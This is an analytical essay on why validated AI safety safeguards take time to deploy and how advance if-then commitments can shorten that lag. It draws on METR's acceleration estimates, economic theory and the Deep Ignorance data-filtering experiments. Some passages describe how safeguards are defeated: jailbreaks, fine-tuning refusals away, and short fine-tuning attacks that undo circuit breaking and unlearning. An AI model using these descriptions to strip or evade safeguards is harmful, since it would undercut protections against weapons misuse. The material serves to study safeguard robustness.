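# Which delays in deploying AI safety methods advance commitments can and cannot remove

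## From a validated safety method to a deployed one

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They can write, program, answer scientific questions and operate software. Only a few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a frontier model, such as a training method, a filter on the model's answers or a control on who can copy it. The deployment lag is the time between researchers showing that a safeguard works and a developer putting it into a product, which can be months or years.

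One proposed way to shorten the delay between validating a safeguard and deploying it is an advance commitment. This is a public or internal promise, made before the need arises, to adopt a safeguard at a stated time or under a stated condition. Whether it shortens the delay depends on the delay's cause, which varies with the stage of model development at which the safeguard is applied.

### How developers build and serve a model

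The work begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text and other data from a very large collection. This takes a great deal of computing and produces the weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. In post-training, a set of shorter stages, the developer trains the model further on example answers, ratings of its output and tasks with checkable solutions, until it behaves like a usable assistant. Bengio and colleagues note that capability gains increasingly come from techniques applied after pretraining, which gives developers a reason to repeat post-training between pretraining runs.

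Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, and each answer uses computing power. The product system is the software around the model. It receives requests, adds the developer's instructions, connects the model to tools such as a web browser, and keeps logs.

Developers can add safeguards at each of these points. Before pretraining, they can filter the data, for instance by removing detailed texts on dangerous pathogens. If someone invents a better filter after the run has begun, the developer must restart the run or wait for the next one to use it. Behavioural training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, happens during post-training. Holden Karnofsky noted in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that users can get round refusals with certain patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks, and that anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals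 away.

Classifiers are separate models that check the main model's inputs and outputs at inference and flag or block harmful material. A developer can add or replace one without retraining the main model, though each check uses computation. An activation probe is a very small classifier that uses the internal states the main model has already computed, so it needs far less computation, but engineers have to refit it when the main model changes. Monitoring is part of the product system. Staff and software search the logs for misuse that wasn't blocked, then close accounts or fix the gap that allowed it. Security controls protect the weights from theft at every stage and apply more to the company's computers and employees than to the model itself.

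These differences suggest that no single cause explains every delay. Securing model weights doesn't require a training run, so waiting for the next run can't explain delays there, and the cost of generating answers can't explain delays in filtering training data, because filtering doesn't add to it.

### When the clock starts

Deployment lag is the time between a method's validation and its routine use in a frontier system. A safeguard is in routine use when it is on by default for the traffic its designers meant it for, or when it is part of every new training run. A trial with a small share of users does not count. The start of the lag is harder to define than the end, because people call methods validated based on very different tests.

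Some safety methods have been tested only on a small model. A university group can run such a test cheaply, but it doesn't show whether the effect holds in a model many times larger. Others have been tested on a frontier model in the laboratory, where testers attack the protected model and record how often they succeed and how much ordinary ability it has lost. The most demanding evidence comes from live traffic. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a laboratory result can make a method look more effective than it is.

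Laboratory tests also reveal little about rare errors. A classifier that wrongly blocks one harmless request in a thousand would make about two mistakes in a test of 2,000 harmless prompts, which would seem negligible. If 700 million people each sent one harmless request a week through it, it would block 700,000 of them each week.

The measured lag depends a good deal on where the count starts. Suppose a team shows an effect on a small model in January 2025, repeats it on a frontier model in September, tries it on a small share of live traffic the following January and turns it on for all users in March 2026. The lag is fourteen months from the small-model result, six from the frontier-model result and two from the live trial. Critics of the industry will tend to quote the first figure, and developers defending their record the last. The broad definition counts any test that shows the effect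 as validation, so it measures the lag from January 2025. Its drawback is that it counts as delay some months in which researchers were still finding out whether the method worked at full scale. A lag figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of test it is measured from.

### Five sources of delay

A retraining cycle is the time between one training run in which a developer can introduce a new training method and the next. Developers have to wait for the next pretraining run to use a new data filter, and for the next round of post-training to use a new form of refusal training. They can add a classifier outside the model without waiting for either.

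Inference cost is the computing a safeguard uses each time someone uses the model. Engineers express it as inference overhead, a percentage of the model's own cost. At 20 per cent overhead, a developer pays for six answers' worth of computing to deliver five, for as long as the safeguard runs.

Engineering integration means making a research prototype run inside a production system. Engineers have to rewrite the prototype for the developer's training or serving code, set the threshold at which it blocks a request, test it with each product, and decide what a user sees when it makes a mistake.

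A safety method has organizational attention when deploying it is someone's job and the company has included that work in its plans and assigned it staff and computing time. A method can have good results and many admirers without any of this.

Competitive pressure is the loss a developer expects if it accepts a cost or delay that its rivals avoid. Customers may move to a cheaper or less restrictive product, or a rival may release its next model first.

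Delays caused by integration and delays caused by lack of attention look alike from outside, because in both cases the method hasn't shipped. They differ in whether work has started. If three engineers have been fitting a probe to the serving system since the spring, the delay comes from integration. If the same probe has been published but no team plans to deploy it, the delay comes from lack of attention, and better engineering tools will not help.

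Inference cost and competitive pressure are separate problems. A developer without rivals would still pay for every extra computation, but it could pass the expense on to customers, who would have nowhere else to go. A developer with rivals has to take the same 20 per cent out of its profit or charge a higher price, which customers can compare with other developers' prices. Engineers can lower the cost by building a smaller classifier, but the pressure falls only when rivals take on similar costs or the developer expects them to.

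The five delays also interact, so the total delay is not simply their sum. Suppose integration takes three months and the next training run starts in five. Integration can start two months late and still finish in time, but if it starts three months late, the method misses the run and has to wait a whole cycle for the next one.

### If-then commitments and frontier safety frameworks

An advance commitment can name a date, but AI developers have more often named a condition. Karnofsky's primer gives the standard definition of these if-then commitments: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." The developer also agrees to delay deployment, development or both if the safeguards would otherwise come too late. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and wrote the primer as an advocate of it.

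Karnofsky's main example is a model that might one day stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, and so greatly increase the number of people able to make them. The trigger, which he calls a tripwire, is the ability to coach a malicious person to the point where they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Once a model has that ability, the developer may deploy the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it. Developers cannot test for the ability directly, because that would involve making and releasing a weapon, so they rely on easier tests, such as questions about biology. Karnofsky therefore includes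 a buffer by requiring the safeguards when tests suggest that the ability is near, before it is clearly present.

The example promise specifies a result but not a method. Refusal training, classifiers and the removal of dangerous knowledge could each help to satisfy it, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular validated method will be deployed. The obligation also depends on the model's capability rather than the method's readiness, so a developer could leave a good classifier unused for two years without breaking its word, provided that no model had reached the trigger. Karnofsky expects some benefit before then, because a company that foresees the dangerous capability in a given number of years can plan for the staff and security it will need by that time.

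A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and which safeguards it will apply. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and rewrote it in February 2026; OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. In the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with a published framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. By then twenty companies had agreed to publish one, sixteen of them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight, so not all of them are if-then commitments in Karnofsky's full sense. Some are no longer purely voluntary,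 because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

### Why a fixed lag matters more when capabilities advance faster

The harm a lag can do depends on how far models advance while it lasts. If capabilities improve at a pace *v* and the lag is *L*, models gain *v* × *L* before the safeguard arrives. If the pace doubles, a developer would have to halve the lag to keep that gain the same.

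The most detailed evidence that the pace has risen comes from a single company. From August to October 2026, METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, at the company's invitation, studying its internal data and interviewing roughly fifteen employees. METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It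 very tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR's overall range is 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also warned that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers and may overstate real progress. It added that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

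Outsiders can check little of this. The acceleration shows most clearly in models that Anthropic has not released, and thezvi conceded in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could still argue from public models alone for a single jump followed by the old rate. Anthropic also had the right to redact the assessment, and METR disclosed that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to verify, but argued that the missing details would have shown rivals how to go faster. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

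Multiplying a six-month lag by these estimates shows how much hangs on the uncertainty.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period | Progress during a six-month lag, in months at the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest result among METR's analyses | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| With other laboratories' models | 1.4 | 8.4 |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 | 11.4 |
| Highest result among METR's analyses | 2.9 | 17.4 |

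Six months is an illustration, but developers already treat much shorter periods as important. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the company's latest model, to improve its security and alignment. According to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, he called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

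The calculation holds the lag constant while the pace rises. That may be too pessimistic, because AI that speeds up capability research could also speed up the engineering of safeguards. METR's estimate covers only capabilities, not how quickly safeguards reach products.

Faster AI progress also shortens the warning that an if-then commitment depends on. At 1.9 times the pace, tests that would have given six months' warning of a dangerous ability give a little over three, assuming the tests still work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

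Anthropic has already had trouble telling when it reached one of its own triggers, a doubling of the pace of progress through AI-assisted research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of the company's share prospectus. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might recognize a significant acceleration only after the fact, and on 2 November it added that this had happened before. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but had found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had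 not. If they had, almost four months passed between the crossing and the declaration.

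## How an advance commitment can shorten a delay

An advance commitment can shorten a deployment lag in four ways. Managers can settle a decision before the need arises, and engineers can start preparing earlier. The developer can divert staff and money to the safeguard from other work. Rivals can change their own plans because they expect the developer to keep the commitment. Each effect depends on a different condition, so a commitment can produce one without the others.

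### The four effects and their conditions

Before engineers can turn on a safeguard, someone has to accept its drawbacks, which may include slower answers, blocked legitimate customers or a delayed release. Without a commitment, the argument over these drawbacks tends to start when a new model is nearly ready and the people launching it have a deadline. A commitment moves the argument earlier, when less depends on the outcome.

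An advance commitment saves time later only if it is specific enough to act on. Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment compared frameworks that differed in this respect. OpenAI's allowed the company to deploy only models that scored "medium" or below for risk once safeguards were in place. Google DeepMind's set capability thresholds but left the company to choose safeguards case by case, so it would still have much to decide when a model reached a threshold. Even with a specific commitment, managers must still decide whether a model has met the trigger, and if the trigger is unclear, that decision can take up the time the commitment saved.

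A commitment also gives engineers a reason to start work before anyone needs the safeguard. For an output filter, they can write the code that passes each answer to a checking model, collect harmful and harmless test prompts, and design the message users see when an answer is blocked. They cannot measure the filter's error rate before researchers have trained it, or test it on a model that does not exist yet. Early preparation therefore helps only to the extent that the work is the same whichever method and model are eventually used, and only if engineers start it before the commitment is triggered.

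The effect on staff and budgets is easiest to see in hiring. Karnofsky's primer quotes a statement by Anthropic about ASL-3, the level of safeguards its policy required for models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic said that several teams, including security and red teaming (staff who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses), had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting the standard in time. A commitment has this effect when missing it would have consequences for someone who controls a budget. If no manager is accountable for the commitment, the engineers are likely to go to a product team with a launch date. Some of the gain may come at the expense of other safety work, because a company can meet a commitment by moving people from projects it made no promises about.

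Bargaining theory explains the effect on rivals. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the economist Thomas Schelling recalled seeing binding commitments used in foreign-aid and military negotiations. In his words, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." An army that burns the bridges behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy who knows this has to expect a fight. Giving up the choice to retreat helps the army only if the enemy knows about it and the army cannot rebuild the bridges in time.

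A safety commitment can influence rivals if they can see it, believe that the developer will keep it, and do better by matching it than by taking advantage of it. The developer can make the commitment visible by publishing a framework. Convincing rivals that it will keep the commitment is harder, because a developer that writes its own framework can also rewrite it. Rivals also have little reason to match the commitment if they see the developer's delay as a chance to win its customers. Karnofsky hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safeguards because they cannot release powerful models without them, but that depends on most companies facing a similar rule.

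### The arithmetic of a head start

Deciding, preparing and staffing early all increase the amount of work that is complete when the trigger arrives. A simple formula shows how much time this can save:

lag after the trigger = max(0, *D* − *a*) + *U* + *W*

*D* is the number of months of work that the developer can specify in advance. This work includes making the decision, finding staff and doing any engineering that does not depend on the final method or model. The head start, *a*, is the number of months of this work completed before the trigger. The term max(0, *D* − *a*) is the work that remains at the trigger. Once it reaches zero, more warning does not shorten the delay.

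*U* is the work that cannot begin until the method or model exists, such as refitting an activation probe to a new model's internal states or measuring how often a new filter blocks harmless requests. *W* is the wait for a training run in which the developer can introduce the method, counted from the day the other work ends. *W* is zero for a filter that sits outside the model.

A commitment can change *a*, by getting people to start earlier, and can reduce the time that decisions take. Managers can adopt one rule that covers several later models, so they do not have to repeat the whole argument for each. A commitment never directly shortens *U*. For example, a promise to fit a probe within a month does not let engineers study the internal states of an unfinished model. Engineers can shorten *U* with better tools, or by redesigning a safeguard so that more of it works with any model, which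 moves work from *U* to *D*. A commitment may give them a reason to do this, but the time saved depends on whether the engineering succeeds. *W* depends on the training calendar, so a head start shortens it only if the method is ready in time for an earlier training run.

In a hypothetical example, a developer wants to add an output filter to a chat product. It needs 2 months to decide, 2 to find staff and 4 to integrate the filter, or 8 in total. An advance commitment lets it decide and find staff before the trigger, so only the 4 months of integration remain. If half of the integration is generic and engineers also build that half beforehand, 2 months remain.

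| Case | *D* | *a* | *U* | Lag after the trigger, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Decision and staffing complete before the trigger | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Generic half of the integration complete as well | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| As above, but work starts only 3.2 months before the trigger | 6 | 3.2 | 2 | 4.8 |

The last row shows how faster AI progress lengthens the lag by shortening the warning. Suppose the developer starts work when its tests suggest that the trigger is near. With six months' warning, it finishes the advance work in time and the lag is 2 months. If AI progresses at 1.9 times the old pace, the warning shrinks to about 3.2 months and the lag grows to 4.8 months. A developer that starts work on the day it makes the promise is less exposed to this problem.

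The formula assumes that the stages happen one after another, although real teams overlap them. It also assumes that the developer notices the trigger at once. If a company takes four months to recognize a crossing, those four months must be added to the result. Engineers can also prepare for the wrong thing. If they build the generic half around one kind of filter and researchers then produce a better kind that needs different code, the head start is shorter than planned.

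### Why a sensible plan can fail when the time comes

People inside a company will prepare for a deadline only if they expect the company to enforce it. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains why a plan that is best when it is made may no longer look best when it is time to carry it out, even if the planner is well informed and has not changed goals.

In one of their examples, society would be better off if nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once houses exist there, it is worth paying for dams and levees to protect them. A government could announce that it will never build flood defences. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they know the government will find it worthwhile to protect the houses once they are standing, so they build on the plain and the government builds the dams.

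Kydland and Prescott also set out the problem for two periods. A government chooses policies *π*₁ and *π*₂, and people make choices *x*₁ and *x*₂. Everyone agrees on a measure of social welfare, *S*(*x*₁, *x*₂, *π*₁, *π*₂). People look ahead, so their first choice depends on both policies, which the function *X*₁(*π*₁, *π*₂) describes. Their second choice follows *X*₂(*x*₁, *π*₁, *π*₂). By the second period *x*₁ lies in the past, and a government that does what is best from then on chooses *π*₂ so that

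∂*S*/∂*x*₂ · ∂*X*₂/∂*π*₂ + ∂*S*/∂*π*₂ = 0

A government planning from the start would add a further term to the left-hand side before setting it to zero:

∂*X*₁/∂*π*₂ · (∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + ∂*S*/∂*x*₂ · ∂*X*₂/∂*x*₁)

This term measures how the policy people expect later changes what they do earlier, and how much that change affects welfare. In the flood example, the term is the benefit of keeping houses off the plain. A government that decides in the second period ignores the term because the government can no longer influence *x*₁. The two plans are the same only when the term is zero.

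In the invented filter example, *x*₁ would be whether engineers build the filter in the months before a release, and *π*₂ would be whether the company would hold back the release until the filter works. If the engineers expect the release to go ahead regardless, they will work on something else. On the planned release date, the company then has to choose between waiting several months and launching without the filter, and it may have good reasons to launch. If the engineers had expected the company to wait, they would have built the filter, and the company would have had little or nothing to wait for. The later decision-maker can weigh the whole future correctly and still choose badly, because nothing makes that person count how expectations about the decision affect earlier choices. Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem is not caused by short-sightedness.

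The comparison is imperfect because a company can tell its employees what to work on, while a government cannot direct private builders in the same way. The problem should be mild where one manager controls all the work, and more serious where a safeguard depends on many teams that set their own priorities.

Kydland and Prescott recommended rules simple enough that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in an emergency. For example, they suggested that Congress could pass rules that take effect only after two years. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that rules add credibility because people can believe an announcement backed by one. If a developer can revise its own framework at any time, its announcements are much less credible. A two-year delay on revisions would make them more credible, but would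 also hold the company to safeguards chosen for models several generations old.

### Deciding sooner and taking effect sooner

Economists who study recessions separate the delay before a policy from the delay after it. Macmillan's *Should Policy Be Active or Passive?*, a textbook chapter, defines the inside lag as the time between a shock to the economy and the policy that responds to it, and the outside lag as the time between that policy and its effect on the economy. A central bank can change interest rates in less than a day, but economists expect the change to take about six months to affect economic activity because firms plan investment far in advance. Changes in US taxes or spending usually have a long inside lag because the president and both houses of Congress must approve them.

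OpenStax's *Practical Problems with Discretionary Fiscal Policy* divides the process more finely, into the time needed to recognize a recession, pass a law and start the projects the law pays for. Passing the law can by itself take longer than the recession. In an example from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, John F. Kennedy was a presidential candidate in 1960 when he received a proposal for a tax cut to end that year's recession. He recommended it to Congress in 1962, and Congress passed it in 1964, three years after the recession had ended.

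Automatic stabilizers avoid this wait. In a recession, more people lose their jobs and apply for unemployment insurance, so it pays out more without another vote in Congress. Macmillan describes such programmes as fiscal policy without an inside lag. The outside lag remains, because households still have to receive the money and spend it. Similarly, an if-then commitment can remove the time that managers spend deciding, but engineers still have to fit the safeguard to the new model.

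*Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* (Sahm, 2019) showed how much preparation a rule can bring forward. Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, proposed that the US government automatically pay every adult a lump sum when the national unemployment rate rises by at least 0.5 percentage points. She wanted to avoid delays like those of 2008, when a law authorizing one-off payments took effect on 13 February but people received their money between May and July. The tax authority had estimated that it needed 60 days to program its systems once lawmakers had settled the details, and it could not send the payments during the peak season for tax returns.

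The programming belongs to *D* in the formula, because the tax authority could have done it before the recession if Congress had already chosen the design. The tax season resembles *W*, because it was a fixed period in the calendar that delayed payments even after Congress had acted.

Sahm also offered a weaker version for politicians who did not want to look inactive in a recession. Congress would settle the size and form of the payments in advance and let agencies build their systems, but would still vote on whether to send the money once the trigger was met. An AI developer could similarly build a filter in advance and let its executives decide later whether to switch it on. This would save engineering time when the filter was needed, but a last-minute argument about cost could still delay its use.

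Sahm could test her trigger against past data, and she found that it would have quickly identified every recession in the previous 50 years without a false alarm. AI developers have no comparable series of past cases to test a capability trigger against.

### The vaccine purchases of 2020

The US effort to obtain COVID-19 vaccines shows which work can be done in advance and which has to wait for results. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, says vaccines normally take about ten years or longer to develop. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), the government announced the programme of that name in May 2020 and had obligated about $13 billion to vaccine development, manufacture and distribution by the end of the year. It contracted for doses in advance and in some cases took on the financial risk of large-scale manufacturing,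 so that companies could start production while clinical trials continued. If a vaccine had failed its trials, the government would have paid for doses that nobody could use.

Gary Disbrow, acting director of the federal agency that develops medical countermeasures, estimated in BNN Bloomberg's *Covid-19 Vaccine Push Lacks a Key Ingredient* that waiting for results from Phase 3, the large final trials, would have delayed the start of manufacturing by six to eight months. If we count from the trial results, manufacturing is part of *D*, and the government's money let it start before those results came in.

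Trials still needed time to establish whether the vaccines worked, even when doses had already been stockpiled. All six companies in the programme collected initial safety and antibody data from a small number of people before starting large trials. The first two emergency authorizations, in December 2020, relied on trials that had followed participants for a median of about two months and showed about 95 per cent efficacy.

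Companies did make the testing faster, but largely by other means. They ran trial phases at the same time and used earlier data from vaccines built with the same technology. One company told GAO that reviewing its Phase 2 data before starting Phase 3 took three weeks instead of the usual six months. The regulator also granted emergency authorization based on less follow-up than a full licence application typically includes, which is six months or more. Government funding covered some testing as well as manufacturing, so it may have helped here too, but a company cannot collect two months of observations any faster by spending more. In Simunaci's *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe*, Moncef Slaoui, the programme's chief scientific adviser, said that his team had worked out which parts of development it could accelerate and which it shouldn't.

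The first Americans outside the trials received a vaccine on 14 December 2020, in the same month as the first authorization. The head start was long enough for the first doses but not for the full order. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about 32 per cent of the 200 million they had contracted to provide by the end of March. Slaoui had predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, which BioCentury judged too optimistic by an order of magnitude. GAO described a shortage of plants that could fill vials, a lack of skilled staff, and waits of 4 to 12 weeks for materials that used to ship within one week. Similarly, an AI developer can turn on a filter for a few users immediately but then need months to find the computing capacity for everyone else.

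The vaccine case is evidence that early work shortens a delay, but it is weaker evidence that a company's own promise will lead to early work, because the government bound itself to pay other organizations. Kydland and Prescott describe a related problem in their discussion of patents. Once an invention exists, society does best by letting everyone copy it, but inventors who expect this will invest less. The government's advance contracts eased this problem by assuring manufacturers that they would be paid. An AI developer that makes a safety commitment has no such buyer and bears the cost itself.

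### The missing comparison

Disbrow's six to eight months is an estimate, because nobody could run the vaccine programme a second time without the early funding. Any claim about how much time an AI commitment saved has the same weakness. If a developer makes a commitment and ships a filter two months after the trigger, nobody can observe when it would have shipped the filter without the commitment.

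One way to estimate how much a commitment shortens a delay is to compare a developer before and after it makes the commitment, but other changes in the meantime could also speed up work on safeguards. For example, the company may have grown, its models may have become more dangerous, or a government may have started to take an interest. Comparing developers that made a commitment with developers that didn't avoids some of these problems but introduces another, because companies that already care about a risk are more likely to make commitments about it.

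Researchers could make a closer comparison within one company by measuring how long it took to finish safeguards that a commitment covered and similar ones that it did not. This holds the company and the period constant. But managers may have promised the safeguards they expected to finish quickly, or may have moved engineers from the other safeguards to meet the deadline. Moving engineers would make the comparison overstate the benefit, because part of the difference would come from slower work on the uncovered safeguards.

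Withdrawn commitments provide another test of whether commitments speed up work. If a company drops a commitment and the work continues at the same speed, the commitment was probably having little effect by then. A slowdown would be harder to interpret, because companies are more likely to drop a commitment when the work is already going badly.

Research on stimulus payments gives an example of a stronger test. Sahm points out that the government sends such payments when the economy is weakening, so a simple comparison of spending before and after can make them look useless. In 2001 and 2008 the tax authority could not pay everyone at once, so it set the order by the last two digits of people's Social Security numbers. Because this order was effectively random, economists could compare people who had been paid with people who would be paid a few weeks later, under the same economic conditions.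 One study of the 2001 payments found that households spent 20 to 40 per cent of the money on nondurable goods, such as food, within three months.

No one assigned safety commitments to AI developers at random. A large developer could in principle run a randomized experiment internally, by choosing at random which of several similar safeguards get a public deadline and recording the progress of all of them. It would have to keep the teams separate, because engineers moving between them would distort the result.

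Without such an experiment, the most useful evidence is a detailed record of dates. If a commitment settled a decision, the record should show that managers approved the safeguard soon after the trigger, with little new argument. If it led to early preparation, the record should show that engineers started before the trigger. If it changed priorities, hiring and budgets should have changed after the company made the commitment. If it affected rivals, their own policies should have changed too, although they may also have been responding to the same news or regulators.

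Testimony can connect these dates to the commitment. Employees know whether colleagues cited it when they asked for staff or objected to a launch, which outsiders cannot see. Anthropic provided evidence of this kind when it gave the ASL-3 standard as the reason for expanding its hiring. Its statement does not show how many people it would have hired without the standard or how many months the extra staff saved, and Anthropic has an interest in presenting its policy as effective. A hiring request written at the time that cited the commitment would be stronger evidence than a manager's later recollection, because its author could not yet know how the work would turn out.

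## Retraining cycles

A safeguard that changes how a model learns can reach users only through a training run that includes it. In the lag formula, *W* is the wait for that run to start. Users then wait for the run and the testing after it to finish.

### Which methods have to wait

Data filters, which keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, have to wait for a new pretraining run. Refusal training and other behavioural methods need only a new round of post-training on an existing pretrained model. Classifiers, account monitoring and weight security can be deployed without retraining the model.

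Developers would save a great deal of time if they could remove knowledge from a model during post-training instead of pretraining. Researchers have tried this, calling it unlearning, with poor results so far. In a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) noted that fine-tuning (further training on a small set of data) on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. A developer that wants to keep knowledge out of a model durably therefore has to wait for the next pretraining run.

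### How often runs happen

The number of models a developer announces is a poor guide to the number of training runs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the safety report that accompanied the model, is dated 30 June 2026. The card for Claude Opus 5 followed on 24 July, and the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic also lists a September release for Sonnet 5.5. That makes five named models in about three months, but Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards.

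These dates do give a minimum number of post-training rounds. A model with its own weights needs at least one round that no other model shares, so Anthropic must have completed at least four for the models it released in those three months. The true number is probably higher, because companies also train models they never release.

Pretraining runs are harder to count. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 and *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describe pretraining followed by post-training, but they don't date either stage or say whether each model had its own pretraining run or shared one with an earlier model. The knowledge cutoff, after which a model has learned little about events, is May 2026 for Opus 5 and June 2026 for Fable 5.1, so the two models probably learned from somewhat different data. But a developer can continue an old pretraining run on newer text, so a later cutoff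 doesn't prove there was a new run.

The *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Opus 5, a disclosure for the European Union, says that Anthropic collected some of the training data as late as July, the month of the release. That data almost certainly went into a late stage of training, which suggests that developers can add new material within weeks of a launch if doing so doesn't require restarting pretraining.

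One pretraining date is public. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the run for its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027, but a single date can't establish the interval between runs. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for its 2026 flagship model, credits years of research and large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't give the number of runs. No frontier developer is known to have disclosed how many runs of either kind it did in 2025 or 2026. Any figure for the pretraining interval is therefore a guess, including those in the examples below.

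### How data filtering works

A pretraining collection contains at least hundreds of millions of documents, so software has to decide which ones to remove. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage filter for removing documents that contain knowledge related to biological weapons. The researchers worked at the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

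The first stage searches each document for terms on a blocklist. The researchers used a language model to compile the list from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two blocked terms, about 92 per cent of the total, stay in the collection without further checks. The rest go to the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to distinguish worrying biology from ordinary biology and general text. The classifier estimates the probability that each document is unsafe, and the filter removes those above a chosen threshold.

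The word search takes very little computation, and the classifier takes little because it reads so few documents. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that it used 0.83 per cent as much computation as training the model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. A larger collection would take longer, but filtering is much less work than the pretraining run that has to follow it.

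Choosing the filtering threshold takes judgement, because a low one removes more dangerous text but also more of the ordinary chemistry and biology that the developer's customers want. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports reducing this loss by removing tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes, instead of whole documents. In its experiments, token filtering reduced the unwanted capability as much as document filtering, with less harm to the capabilities worth keeping. A developer has to wait for another pretraining run to apply each improvement of this kind.

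### What the filtering experiments found

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), on 550 billion tokens. By comparison, Anthropic reports using more than 10 trillion tokens of text for Opus 5. O'Brien and colleagues' models differed only in their data. The strictest filter used no classifier and removed every document the blocklist caught, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents.

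The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. They removed questions that a model could answer by spotting patterns in the choices. When models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, those trained on filtered data did about as well as random guessing. In the ordinary multiple-choice format, they scored lower than the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, lowered scores slightly more in that format.

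The paper reports no loss of unrelated abilities, but EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the same work, mentions a slight drop in general knowledge under the strictest filter.

Filtering had its largest advantage when the researchers tried to undo the safeguards. They fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the text the filter was meant to remove, over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models learned some of it but still scored below the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking failed early in the same attack, and also when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The attack took only 17 hours on two chips, so a determined group could run a longer one. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training text would be harder to obtain than computing time, and note that the WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

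Filtering did not stop models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt. When given a passage containing the answer, the filtered models performed nearly as well as the unfiltered one, which matters for products that can search the web. No defence withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for precise facts, which appear in few documents, than for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests.

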